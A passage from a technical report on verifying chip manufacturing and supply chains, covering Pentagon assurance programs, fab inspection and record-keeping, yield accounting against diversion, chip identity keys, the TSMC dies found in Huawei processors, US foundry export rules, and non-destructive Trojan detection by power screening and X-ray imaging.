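The panel supported quantifiable assurance but said the method was still a prototype, with no clear definition of success and no settled answer about who would analyze the data or what it would cost. According to the Pentagon's figures, fewer than four full-time staff worked on the pilot programs. The panel could not work out how much the Pentagon was spending on the method overall. It also warned that success depended on whether foundries in the United States and abroad were willing to share their data, which the Pentagon is too small a customer to demand.

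The panel wanted to keep both of the Pentagon's approaches. It proposed adding separate protections to ordinary commercial production as each program needed them. Data checks would protect integrity, and restrictions on people would protect export-controlled or classified work. Cost estimates for the classified option ranged from $200 million to $5 billion, and the panel considered none of them credible without further analysis.

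Some in the industry had been more skeptical. *Zero Trust for Hardware Supply Chains* (2021), from the US defense industry association NDIA, said the effort's principle of trusting nothing without evidence was unproven for hardware, with unknown costs and effectiveness. It warned that a poor version could create a false sense of security. Two of its 11 principal authors worked for GlobalFoundries, which benefits from the accreditation system, but the panel found the method similarly immature.

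### Is the fab really the safest stage?

The panel's ranking is convincing if the attacker is an outsider or a rogue employee. To tamper with an advanced chip inside the fab, they would have to understand other people's design, then get a change past colleagues and automated measurements. The manufacturer would investigate anything odd because odd wafers cost it money. An attacker with a choice would probably have a better chance in a design office or a test house.

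The ranking is much less reliable if the manufacturer is dishonest. The panel expected someone to detect tampering in the fab, but the people best placed to detect it work for the manufacturer, which can tell them to ignore an alarm. Tampering would still be difficult, because the manufacturer would have to find a useful change to make among billions of transistors, and any of the engineers involved might talk. But the likelihood should be rated higher than "low" when the manufacturer is responsible for detecting its own tampering. Since the panel rated the consequences as high, the fab would then belong much nearer the top of the list.

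A state that controls the manufacturer can reduce even these difficulties by ordering other companies to help and staff to keep quiet. The panel, which was advising a US buyer on using suppliers in the United States and allied countries, did not consider this case. Its ranking is therefore of little use to a treaty negotiator concerned with a rival's fabs.

NDIA's earlier industry study, *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017), was less reassuring than the panel about commercial fabs. It warned that someone could copy the design files at any stage of ordinary commercial fabrication, alter them and return them to the fab. Its contributors included accredited suppliers, which gain when buyers distrust commercial fabs. The warning still applies to an honest manufacturer that controls its files poorly, so the ranking depends partly on how well each fab protects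 its computers.

### IBM's in-line inspection method

If the manufacturer may be dishonest, somebody else can take the measurements. Effendi Leobandung of IBM presented a method of this kind at a NIST workshop in January 2026. NIST's *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (2026) describes it as a nondestructive way to detect malicious tampering during fabrication from in-line data. The description gives no technical details, but two earlier IBM patent filings probably show the general approach.

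*Inspection and Identification to Enable Secure Chip Processing* (Leobandung and Haensch, 2020) proposes installing an inspection tool in the fab, controlled by a third party. After each major patterning step, the tool scans every die, for example with an electron microscope, and compares the printed pattern with the original design. The fab then removes any wafer that fails. Physical and electronic protections are meant to keep the fab's staff from interfering with the tool.

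A second tool identifies each die by deliberately damaging perhaps 10 to 1,000 randomly chosen bits in a small memory. The damage is invisible during production, but an electrical test at the end shows which bits fail. The pattern of failed bits serves as the die's serial number. Leobandung and Haensch argue that a counterfeiter could not copy it, because taking the chip apart to find the damaged bits would create many new defects. Unlike the pattern inspection, this tool requires a small addition to the chip's design.

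Inspecting each layer isn't enough if someone can swap the wafer between inspections. After each inspection, the wafer goes back to the fab's own line, where the next layer covers the one just checked. Nobody can uncover the old layer without damaging the wafer, so the inspector needs to know that the wafer that returns is the same one that passed before. *Secure semiconductor wafer inspection utilizing film thickness* (Leobandung, 2022), a patent, proposes measuring a layer's thickness at several places and storing the results as a fingerprint. When the wafer comes back, the tool measures the same places again, and a mismatch means that the wafer isn't authentic. A match is good evidence that nobody swapped the wafer, but weaker evidence that nobody changed a part that the tool didn't measure.

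IBM appears to have published no test results for the method, so its detection rate, false-alarm rate and cost are unknown. Speed could be a serious problem. At 5 nm per pixel, an image of a whole 300 mm wafer has about 2.8 quadrillion pixels, and a microscope that recorded a billion pixels a second would take about a month to scan one layer. An advanced chip has dozens of patterned layers, so a practical system would have to use many beams at once, accept coarser images or inspect only some of the dies.

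The fab's owner might also refuse, because detailed images of every layer would show an outsider much of how the fab makes its chips, which is what foundries guard most closely. The tool could store the images internally and report only whether each die passed, but then the owner, like the inspecting party, would have to trust the tool.

### When the manufacturer writes the records

Without an independent tool of this kind, an inspector has to rely on the manufacturer's own records. Even the results of final electrical tests usually go into a database that the foundry or test house maintains, according to *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management*. A manufacturer willing to tamper with a chip would presumably also be willing to falsify the records.

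Records can be unreliable at an honest fab too. *Securing fab data from IP protection to vendor governance*, published by the chip industry's trade association, SEMI, warns that older factory systems hold sensitive data without modern protection, and that engineers' computers can connect networks that should be separate. Equipment suppliers often have high-level access so they can maintain and adjust their machines. An outsider who got in by one of these routes might be able to alter the records without the manufacturer's knowledge.

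Signed logs help with this second problem. The recording system computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the record, and signs it with a secret key. Each new entry also includes the hash of the previous one, so nobody can delete or change an old entry without breaking the chain. A manufacturer that holds the key could still rebuild the whole chain with false entries, but the inspecting party would notice if the system had already sent it each hash as soon as it was created. The hashes reveal nothing useful about the recipe, so the manufacturer could accept sending them more easily than sharing the data. But a signature only shows that a record has not changed since it was signed, not that the original reading was correct.

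Independent sensors can help check whether a reading is true, and some could be less intrusive than IBM's inspection tool. For example, a meter on a machine's power supply could show when the machine ran while revealing much less about what it did. The inspecting party could then compare those times with the log and ask about any unexplained run. However, the sensors would be in the manufacturer's building, and the manufacturer would control each wafer's route. A sensor provides no evidence about wafers that never pass it, or about another building.

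Cross-checking records against other data makes them harder to falsify. For example, a record that a lot spent four hours in one machine should match the machine's settings, its use of power and chemicals, the lot's arrival at the next step and later measurements of that layer. Outside the fab, equipment suppliers with remote access may hold their own copies of machine data, and a buyer can repeat the electrical tests. Coleman also suggests that designers add "canary" structures to a chip to check some critical manufacturing steps separately. Using more sources that the manufacturer doesn't control increases the number of people it would have to deceive or recruit.

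The panel also wanted independent experts to work alongside the supplier and check its compliance. Someone on site could choose a lot without warning, follow it through several machines and check the log against what happened. This would be a better test than reviewing a data package that the manufacturer had weeks to prepare.

Together these measures should make tampering by an outsider or a single employee quite risky. A dishonest manufacturer would need more people to take part, which makes a leak more likely. A state that controlled the fab, its suppliers and its staff could still produce consistent false records that analysis could not reliably distinguish from true ones. The inspecting party would then need evidence from the chips themselves.

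### What became of the Pentagon's effort

The effort continues under the name "evidence-based assurance", which appears in the Pentagon's June 2025 instruction. The new name fits the panel's finding that buyers can evaluate assurance with evidence but can't quantify it. An undated Department of Defense program page still describes quantifiable assurance as the program's method.

The NSA released the technical guidance on August 25, 2026, more than a year after the instruction. It includes a catalog of threats to custom chips and a set of best practices for the lowest level of assurance. Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development* reports that the catalog covers 18 categories of compromise, including design requirements, computer systems and design software. The best practices appear to succeed the draft standard that the pilot tested, so turning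 the pilot into published guidance for one level took about three years. Rambus, a chip technology company, describes the document as the first of three and notes that it does not replace the existing rules on trusted suppliers. Guidance for the higher levels, which cover chips whose failure would do more damage, has not yet been published.

The Pentagon's manufacturing programs have concentrated on access to American fabs. Soldier Systems reported that RAMP and three related programs would all use quantifiable assurance. One of them, RAMP-C, helped military contractors design chips for Intel's most advanced process. When Intel announced RAMP-C's completion in July 2026, it described the result as trusted domestic manufacturing and did not mention quantifiable assurance. That month DMEA was also seeking bids for contracts worth up to $500 million to speed up access to US foundries (Jamison,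 2026, *DMEA Issues Solicitation for Potential $500M Rapid Assured Access Contract Vehicle*). Bidders must operate US foundries that are already qualified for production. Using domestic fabs gives the Pentagon more legal power over its suppliers, but it still needs a way to check whether a particular lot followed the approved design.

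## Counting chips and tracing where they go

Checking how many chips a fab made and where they went is easier than checking what their circuits do. An inspector can count wafers and dies without seeing the design or much of the process data.

Some US rules already depend on such counts. Under license conditions published in the Federal Register (2026), a company's shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of its shipments to customers for use in the United States. A company that ships 400,000 chips for US use may send up to 200,000 to China and Macau. If it overstated the US figure by 10,000, it could send 5,000 too many. The company must also avoid diverting foundry capacity that would otherwise serve US customers. That condition is harder to check because nobody can count the chips a fab would have made instead.

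### Balancing the account

A chip account works like a warehouse inventory. The inspector tries to make two sums balance:

- Wafers started = wafers finished + wafers scrapped + wafers still in production
- Dies on finished wafers = good dies shipped + good dies in stock + rejected dies

Wafers spend months in the fab, so the inspector also needs an opening inventory and has to follow each lot to the end. The inspector can easily confirm the number of dies per wafer by looking at a wafer. The yield is the hardest figure to check, because working and faulty dies usually look the same.

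Suppose a fab finishes 10,000 wafers, each with 62 large dies of roughly the size used in AI processors, for a total of 620,000 dies. If the true yield is 70%, 434,000 of them work. If the fab reports 68%, it declares only 421,600 and can keep the other 12,400. Yields vary from lot to lot and usually rise as engineers improve a process, so an outsider would have no particular reason to doubt the lower figure.

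False scrap records have a similar effect. If the fab recorded 200 intact wafers as broken, it would gain another 12,400 dies, of which about 8,700 would work.

Dies also do not divide neatly into good and bad. Designers often switch off a die's faulty section and sell the die as a cheaper product. A die that fails the test for the best product may still be useful for AI, so the account needs a separate entry for each grade.

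### Narrowing the gap

One remedy is for the inspector to watch the electrical tests, or to receive the results directly from the testing machine. The inspector can catch a large misstatement by checking a sample of wafers. Suppose yields vary between wafers with a standard deviation of eight percentage points, and the inspector watches the tests of 100 randomly chosen wafers. The sample's average yield would have a standard error of 8 / √100 = 0.8 points. A two-point lie is 2.5 times as large, so the inspector would probably notice it. A half-point lie, amounting to 3,100 dies, would be too small to distinguish reliably from sampling error. To catch it equally well, the inspector would have to watch 1,600 wafers, about a sixth of the run. The inspector would also need to check the pass marks, since a test that is too strict fails good dies.

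Destroying the rejects is a stronger measure because a fab then gains nothing by lying about its yield. A fab that reports a 68% yield has to hand over 198,400 rejects for destruction. If the true yield is 70%, it has only 186,000 faulty dies, so it must either destroy 12,400 good ones or hand over fewer than it reported. The inspector doesn't need to know which dies work. But someone has to guard the wafers between testing and destruction, and confirm that the rejects are real dies from those wafers. Fabs also keep some rejects to study why they failed, and these need a separate log.

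A neutral third party of the kind Ilhan and colleagues suggest could keep the yield confidential by counting the rejects and telling the inspecting party only whether the account balances.

Later stages of production can be used to cross-check the fab's chip count. A bare die is of little use until a packager mounts it, and AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor die. Only a few companies make this memory in large volumes. If each processor uses one die and six stacks, 12,400 hidden processors would need 74,400 stacks. The fab would have to obtain them from companies that keep their own sales records, and would need a packager willing to leave the work unrecorded.

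Memory counts have errors too, since some stacks fail and some sit in warehouses. The 434,000 good dies in the example would need about 2.6 million stacks. If the memory count were accurate to within 1%, it could be off by about 26,000 stacks, enough for 4,300 processors, so this check would expose the two-point lie but not a half-point one.

All these methods apply to fabs the inspecting party knows about. Comparing a fab's purchases of blank wafers with its declared wafer starts may reveal unrecorded production at that fab, but finding a secret fab is a job for treaty inspectors and intelligence agencies.

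### Giving each chip an identity

Tracing chips after they leave the fab requires a way to tell them apart. A serial number printed on the package is cheap but easy to copy. A better method is to put a secret cryptographic key inside the chip and list the matching public key in a registry. Only a holder of the secret key can produce a valid signature, which anyone can check with the public key.

Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an article from a blockchain research organization that wants more trustworthy hardware, explains how this works in secure processors today. When the chip starts up, a protected circuit checks the low-level software and signs a report about it with the secret key. An attestation service, often run by the chip's designer, compares the signature with its registry. If they match, it issues a certificate that the data center's customers can inspect. Customers have to trust the service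 not to issue false certificates.

They also have to trust whoever loaded the key not to have kept a copy. Flashbots therefore rejects key injection, the common method of generating the key outside the chip and writing it in. The chip can instead generate its own key from random electrical noise, or derive one from tiny manufacturing differences that no fab can reproduce. The second technique is called a physical unclonable function, and in principle, trying to examine those differences destroys the key.

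As many as 10 parties may have access to a chip during packaging, testing and the other steps before delivery. If the chip generates its key only when it reaches the data center, none of them can copy the key beforehand. But the key also can't identify the chip before then. Flashbots favors combining the two techniques, which may solve this problem, because the manufacturing differences exist from the start and could identify the chip before it has a key.

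The table shows what printed numbers and secret keys reveal when something goes wrong.

| What happened | Printed serial number | Secret key in the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Someone swapped the chip | Misses the swap if the substitute has a copied label | Reveals the swap, because the substitute lacks the key |
| Someone copied the key | Irrelevant | Lets an impostor pass as the genuine chip |
| Someone altered the circuits before the chip got its key | Reveals nothing | Reveals nothing |
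| The fab made an extra chip and never registered it | Reveals nothing unless someone looks up the number | Reveals the chip only if someone asks it to identify itself |

A registry might detect a copied key if two devices used it at the same time in different places, but it would not if the original chip were switched off or destroyed. A valid signature therefore shows that somebody with the key replied, and it identifies the chip only if nobody else has the key.

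### Custody from the fab to the data center

A custody record should list each chip's identity, the time and place of every handover, and the parties to it. If the sender and the receiver both sign each entry, neither can change it alone. The receiver should also query the chip itself, because scanning the label doesn't verify which chip is in the box.

Even a perfect record shows only who held the chip at the last check. The owner could move it to another country the next day. To know where it is now, someone has to check again, either in person or by getting a response from the chip over a network.

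Knowing who has a chip also doesn't show who is using it, because customers can rent computing power from abroad. Partly to address this, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued a rule in November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license for chips bound for foreign data centers that supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of raw computing speed, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Roughly 750 NVIDIA H100 processors would reach that threshold.

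The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. That month the Department of Commerce (2026) and the Department of Justice published an update on their investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company.

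Large cloud companies have their own reason to check the hardware they receive, because their customers rely on it to keep data confidential. In a talk on accepting secure chips into data centers at NIST's January 2026 workshop, Jeff Andersen of Google and Eric Eilertson of Microsoft said that cloud providers must verify that their hardware is authentic and can't do so alone. This is plausible because a cloud company sees a chip only after many others have handled it. The company can test whether the chip holds a registered key, but it needs the chip's maker to explain how the key got there and who might have copied it.

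Companies could cooperate more easily if they kept records in the same form. In April 2024, more than 250 technical experts, mostly from the chip industry, discussed what was missing. NIST's *CHIPS R&D Semiconductor Supply Chain Trust and Assurance Data Standards Workshop* reports that they submitted over 120 ideas at that event and a companion workshop. Their top priority for the supply chain was shared definitions for tracing materials and data over a product's whole life. They also wanted a better database of existing standards and more precise identifiers that would work at large scale. Because the industry still needs shared definitions, a common register of chips is a long way off.

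Progress since then seems slow. SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* (2026) describes a framework that Prabhu Jayanna of the chip designer AMD presented at a trade show. Every major step, from wafer fabrication to distribution, would leave a permanent record. Digital signatures would link these records to the design files and the finished chip, and outside auditors would review the results. The framework is sensible, but SEMI goes too far in claiming that the signatures prevent the insertion of Trojans. As with factory logs, a dishonest fab could sign a false record, and the auditors would need some other way to detect it.

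### The TSMC dies in Huawei's processors

In the best-documented custody failure in AI chips, Huawei obtained dies that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, even though TSMC apparently kept honest records. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company, is on a US list that restricts its access to advanced technology. Sophgo, which is linked to the cryptocurrency-mining machine maker Bitmain, was not on the list when it ordered the dies.

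In October 2024, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI processor that contains several dies. Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?* reports that TechInsights found TSMC had made one of the dies, and that TSMC then informed the US and Taiwanese governments. The die reportedly matched the one Sophgo had ordered. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied ever doing business with Huawei, directly or indirectly, according to Clarke's *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*.

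By then Huawei had built up a large stock. Unnamed government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. That estimate is about 160 times the 12,400 dies in the yield example. A year after the discovery, TechInsights still found TSMC dies in multiple samples of a newer Huawei processor, the Ascend 910C, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

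A wafer count at TSMC would not have exposed the scheme. As far as anyone has reported, TSMC started the wafers openly, recorded the good dies and shipped them to a paying customer, so its records could have balanced. Secret keys in the dies would probably not have helped either, because the designer decides whether a chip has an identity circuit and who keeps the registry, and in this case the people behind the design were deceiving the foundry.

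The weak point was the check on the customer. Sophgo wasn't on the restricted list, so comparing its name with the list revealed nothing. A more thorough check would have included finding out who would use so many large AI dies, and whether Sophgo had products and buyers to match. A foundry also has the layout of every chip it makes, so it could compare new orders with published images of restricted companies' chips. It isn't public whether TSMC tried any of this, but nothing it did stopped the shipments.

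Memory sales records might have given an earlier warning. The 910C samples also contained parts from Samsung and SK Hynix, including an older type of high-bandwidth memory, so somebody had to gather a lot of memory for processors that Sophgo did not appear to be selling. But to notice this, the foundry and the memory makers would have had to pool their sales data, and they had little reason to do that for a customer nobody suspected.

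### The foundry due-diligence rule

The US Commerce Department first responded by ordering TSMC to stop shipping advanced chips of 7 nm or smaller to Chinese customers, starting November 11, 2024, according to GZERO Media (2024). In January 2025, BIS issued a general rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry due-diligence rule. It covers the fabs that make wafers and the outside companies that package and test chips.

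The rule changed who has to prove what. Before, a foundry could ship a chip unless it had reason to think that the chip was restricted. Now it must presume that any logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below is a restricted AI processor and needs an export license. A Korean trade-press report, 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다*, describes three ways to overcome the presumption:

- The designer is one that the US government has approved or authorized.
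- The foundry verifies the chip itself.
- One of 24 approved packaging companies packages the chip and confirms that it has fewer than a set number of transistors, normally 30 billion.

The transistor limit is useful because a packager can check it without relying on the customer's account of what the chip is for. Chips for phones and cars mostly fall below the limit, and the most powerful AI processors are far above it. Sending the dies to an approved packager also means the customer doesn't receive them until someone has checked the finished product.

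If the rule had existed in 2023, it would probably have blocked Sophgo's order, because TSMC would have needed either a license or a packager's confirmation. A 2026 letter to BIS on the Senate Banking Committee's website argues that the rule makes such diversion much harder. But the rule could still fail if an approved designer is dishonest, or if a front company splits a powerful processor into several dies that each stay under the limit.

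### Where the rule stands in late 2026

For about 18 months, companies disagreed about how much of the foundry rule still applied. The rule relied partly on worldwide license requirements for AI chips set by a separate regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce. In August 2026 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, asked BIS in a published letter to clear up the confusion (*Moolenaar*, 2026). He warned that foundries might read the announcement as letting them ship unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the required checks, the same kind of export that had supplied Huawei. Many companies had apparently kept to the stricter reading anyway.

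The November 2026 rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the presumption for foundries and tightened its exceptions. If a designer or its ultimate parent company is based in China, Russia or another country of concern, or in one of the five countries with the new license requirement, the foundry can no longer rely on its own verification or on a packager's transistor count. The only remaining exception is for designers with US approval. The change is reportedly meant to stop Chinese-backed front companies in Southeast Asia from splitting up their designs.

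The new rule took effect on November 19, and BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, so the details may still change. Within days, TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers (Morales 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*). Because the presumption covers decade-old processes, it could disrupt supplies of ordinary chips for phones, televisions and cars. Morales also notes that fabs can no longer infer a chip's performance from the specifications their customer provides.

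The US government does not appear to have announced a penalty against TSMC over the Huawei dies. Penalties for export violations are rising, as CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* found in September 2026, and Congress is considering larger fines. A large fine would give foundries a stronger reason to investigate their customers. But the evidence in this case came from an outside laboratory that had only the finished processor and saw none of TSMC's records.

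## Testing finished chips without destroying them

The laboratory that found TSMC's dies inside Huawei's processors had to take the processors apart, which is practical for only a few samples. To test every chip in a shipment, an inspector needs methods that leave the chips working. The inspector can run each chip and check its outputs, compare its power use or emissions with those of a chip known to be good, or look inside it with infrared light or X-rays.

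Checking the actual chip also removes a doubt about custody. bunniestudios' *Infra-Red, In Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, a hardware engineer's blog post, points out that other inspection methods examine either samples that only represent the owner's chip or chips sent to a distant laboratory, which pass through many strangers' hands before they come back.

### Electrical testing

Every chip already goes through electrical tests that compare its output with the output expected from the design. Engineers can't try every possible input, so they list likely manufacturing faults, such as a wire stuck at one value, and choose inputs that would expose each one. Hardware Trojans aren't on that list, and a chip containing one still gives the correct outputs and passes if the Trojan stays inactive during the test.

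CCC and SRC's *Research Needs for Secure, Trustworthy, and Reliable Semiconductors*, from a January 2013 workshop of US academic, industry and government experts, found that chipmakers mostly check whether a chip does what it was designed to do, not whether it does anything else. Participants attributed part of the problem to specifications, which describe what a chip should do but usually omit what it should not do. Passing the tests therefore confirms only the behavior listed in the specification. Chips have become far more complex since 2013, which makes unlisted behavior harder to find.

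Chips have too many possible inputs to test them all. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 64 input bits, and so 2^64 possible inputs, or about 1.8 × 10^19. Testing them all at a billion inputs a second would take about 585 years. A million testers working in parallel could finish in about five hours, but they would need about 10^16 years for a circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers, which has 2^128 possible inputs.

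Random testing doesn't help much either. If a Trojan reacts to only one of the 2^64 inputs, a full day of random tests at a billion a second has about a 1 in 210,000 chance of triggering it. Real chips are even harder to test because their output also depends on what they have stored from earlier inputs. A chip with just 1,000 bits of memory has 2^1000 possible internal states, and an AI processor holds hundreds of millions of bits on the die.

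Engineers can avoid some of this arithmetic with formal verification, which proves mathematically that a design has a certain property for every input. According to CCC and SRC, chip companies use it to prove, for example, that a circuit adds numbers as the relevant standard requires. But the proof applies to the design file, so it provides no evidence that the fab made the chip from that file without changing anything.

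Electrical testing can still expose a cheap counterfeit or a different chip sold under the same label. A regulator could also use it to confirm that an AI chip with a built-in license check stops working when the license expires, but this test could not rule out a secret input that makes the chip work again.

### Power use, timing and emissions

Extra circuitry slightly increases a chip's power use, because transistors draw current when they switch and leak a little when idle. It can also slow the signals on any wire it connects to and change the radio waves and faint light that the chip gives off. Engineers call these effects side channels. Attackers have long used them to extract secret keys, but an inspector can also use them to look for extra circuitry, by recording a chip while it runs a fixed program and comparing the recording with one from a reference chip.

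This method has an advantage over electrical testing because it may detect a Trojan before the Trojan does any harm. A Trojan that waits for a particular input has to monitor the inputs, which uses power even when the outputs are correct.

A Trojan is hard to detect from a chip's speed or power use because no two chips are identical. Tiny differences in layer thickness and wire width make some chips of the same design run faster or use more power than others. Suppose someone adds a Trojan with 10,000 transistors to an AI processor with 80 billion. If every transistor used the same amount of power, the Trojan would add 0.0000125% to the total. If the power use of normal chips varies by about 3%, that variation is 240,000 times as large as the Trojan's effect.

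Repeating the measurement averages out instrument errors but not real differences between chips. Running a program that leaves most of the chip idle works better. If only a thousandth of the chip were active and that part contained the Trojan, the Trojan's share of the power would rise a thousandfold, but the normal variation would still be about 240 times as large as the Trojan's power use. Inspectors can do better by studying the detailed pattern of power use over time instead of the total, but temperature and aging also affect that pattern.

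### Finding a trustworthy reference

Comparing a chip with a reference chip can reveal a Trojan only if the reference chip doesn't contain it. If someone alters one die or swaps a few chips during delivery, the inspector can compare them with the rest of the batch. But if the Trojan is in a mask, a reference chip from the same run contains it too, so the comparison won't reveal it.

One solution is to record the power use of several chips, then take those chips apart and check their circuits against the approved layout. If the circuits match, the recordings can serve as the reference for testing other chips. Errors in the destructive inspection carry over to the power test, but the test can extend the result from a few chips to a whole shipment.

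An inspector could instead calculate the expected power use from the design, but an accurate calculation would require detailed data about the manufacturing process, which the foundry would have to supply. Because AI processors contain many copies of the same core, an inspector could also compare the cores on one die, which would cancel out much of the variation between chips. This comparison could reveal a change to one core, but not a change that the designer or foundry had made to all of them.

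### The January 2026 power-screening study

Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026), a Cornell University team with Pentagon funding, tested a fast form of power screening in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*. They used one XMEGA microcontroller, a small, simple processor of the kind that reads sensors or enables motors in a drone. The controller encrypted short messages while an inexpensive instrument recorded its power use.

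The team recorded 2,000 traces, each the power record of one run, with the original software and 2,000 with altered software. It trained a machine-learning model on 1,600 of the original-software traces and used the other 400 to set the alarm thresholds. The training data included no altered traces, so the model had to learn normal power use and flag anything different. The model caught 93.2% of the altered traces with the threshold set for 1% false alarms, and 97.1% with it set for 5%.

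Those averages conceal large differences between the alterations. The team also tested four of them separately, with 1,000 traces each.

| Alteration | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computation on certain inputs | 100% | 100% |
| Added delay after encryption | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Small error in the encrypted output | 52.6% | 70.1% |
| Hidden command, not used during the test | 0% | 0% |

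The result for the hidden command shows a general limit of power screening, which gives an inspector evidence only about what the chip does during the chosen program. Thummala and colleagues included this case expecting the model to fail. However, it is odd that the model flagged none of these traces, because if it could not tell them from clean ones, it should have flagged about 5% by chance at the looser setting. The traces with the hidden command also scored as more normal than the clean ones in the reported statistics. Something unrelated to tampering, such as a small drift between recordings, may have affected these scores and could have affected the successful results too.

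A bigger limitation is that all the traces came from one controller in one session, so the experiment contained none of the variation between chips that makes power screening difficult. The 93.2% is a share of traces, not chips, although the paper sometimes refers to "devices". The team also altered only software, never a circuit. The study is therefore decent evidence that power use can reveal altered software on a simple controller, but weak evidence about hardware Trojans.

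Thummala and colleagues' model is trained on devices that someone has already authenticated, so their method still depends on a trusted reference, although they say it needs no trusted reference hardware.

Even if the detection rates applied to chips, an inspector would have many false alarms to investigate. In a shipment of 100,000 chips with 10 altered ones, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 1,000 good chips along with nine altered ones. The test could still be useful because it would cut the number of chips to examine by about 99%. Recording 2,000 traces took minutes, while X-ray or destructive analysis can take days per part. Thummala and colleagues propose using the method as a filter between ordinary electrical tests and slower laboratory work.

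AI chips are far more complex than the XMEGA used in this experiment. The XMEGA runs one simple program, so a few extra instructions make up a noticeable part of its activity. An AI processor has tens of billions of transistors, runs thousands of calculations at once, and adjusts its speed and voltage as it heats up. The inspector would need a separate model for each type of chip and test program, and might have to retrain it after a change in software, clock speed or voltage. The study provides no detection rate for chips this complex.

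Thummala and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know the exact test inputs, the measurement period or the alarm thresholds, and can't touch the equipment. These assumptions would also be hard to maintain between rival states. Detailed power measurements can reveal secret keys, so a manufacturer would probably want to examine both the equipment and the procedure before allowing the test. The more it learned, the more easily it could design a change that the test would miss.

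### Looking inside with infrared light

Silicon is transparent to some infrared light, so a suitable camera can image a chip's circuits through the back of the die. Large processors usually sit with the back of the silicon facing up, so removing the lid and cooling hardware may be enough to expose it. The method leaves the circuits intact, and an owner could use it without sending the chip away.

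Anyone who downloads software can compute its hash and compare it with the publisher's, but there is no convenient equivalent for checking hardware just before use, according to slides on infrared inspection from 38C3, a 2024 hacker conference. A non-destructive test would be valuable at that point because the chip could have been swapped since its last inspection.

Infrared images are too blurry to show individual transistors. The light has a wavelength of about 1,000 nm, and an ordinary microscope can't separate details much closer together than half a wavelength, or 500 nm. *New X-ray world record*, a 2024 news release from the Paul Scherrer Institute, a Swiss research center, puts the density of advanced chips at more than 100 million transistors per square millimeter, so a 500 nm square contains at least 25. Special lenses can improve the resolution somewhat, but not enough. An inspector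 could use infrared images to notice a different die or a large block that should not be there, but would probably miss a small change.

### How X-ray ptychography works

X-rays have much shorter wavelengths and pass through metal as well as silicon. In a hospital scanner, X-rays cross the patient from many angles and a computer combines the results into a three-dimensional image. Chip laboratories use similar machines. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector for fast, lab-based nanoscale x-ray* (February 2026) reports that commercial ones typically resolve details of 300 nm to 1 micrometer (1,000 nm), and that the machine in the study could image features of 160 nm. That is good progress for a laboratory instrument, but it is still too coarse for the finest wires in an advanced processor, which are only tens of nanometers apart.

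The main obstacle is that nobody has made an X-ray lens good enough to image such small structures. Ptychography does not need one. A narrow X-ray beam shines on one spot of the chip, the structures inside scatter it, and a detector records the resulting pattern of light and dark areas. The chip then moves a tiny distance, so that the next spot overlaps the previous one, and the detector records another pattern. Because the spots overlap, each part of the chip contributes to several patterns. A computer searches for the structure that best fits all of them.

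That produces an image from one direction. To get a three-dimensional image, the researchers rotate the chip and repeat the scan at many angles.

The beam has to be coherent, meaning that its waves are in step, as in a laser. Bright, coherent X-rays come from a synchrotron, a ring-shaped particle accelerator whose magnets bend the path of very fast electrons, making them give off X-rays. The Swiss team used the Swiss Light Source at the Paul Scherrer Institute. *The Naked Chip* (Levi and Aeppli, 2022) describes this synchrotron as one of the 15 brightest sources of coherent X-rays built so far. An inspector couldn't install one at a data center, and sending chips to a synchrotron would create another custody problem.

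### The Swiss results from 2017 to 2024

In 2017 a team led by Mirko Holler at the Paul Scherrer Institute used X-rays to image chips in three dimensions at a resolution of 14.6 nm. One of the chips was an off-the-shelf Intel processor made at 22 nm. The images showed the copper wiring and flaws in the connections between layers. But the team had to cut out a pillar about 10 µm wide, because X-rays could not pass through the whole chip from the side. A three-dimensional image needs many views, and the equipment could image a 5 µm square in just under a minute, according to Physics World's *Researchers see inside integrated circuits at high resolution*.

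The team's next version, published in 2019, did not need a pillar. The researchers tilted the chip so that the beam took a shorter path through it, then rotated the chip in its own plane. This technique, called laminography, let them zoom in on any part of a flat chip. They scanned a 0.3 mm square of a 16 nm chip at a resolution of 500 nm in 30 hours, then spent another 60 hours scanning a region 40 µm wide at 19 nm.

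In a simple test for tampering, the team also put a small flaw into the design file for the wiring layer closest to the silicon, then compared that file with the scan. Levi and Aeppli, who both worked on the project, report that the difference was immediately obvious. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew what they had changed, the region was tiny, and the experiment did not measure how often false alarms would occur when comparing billions of wires and transistors.

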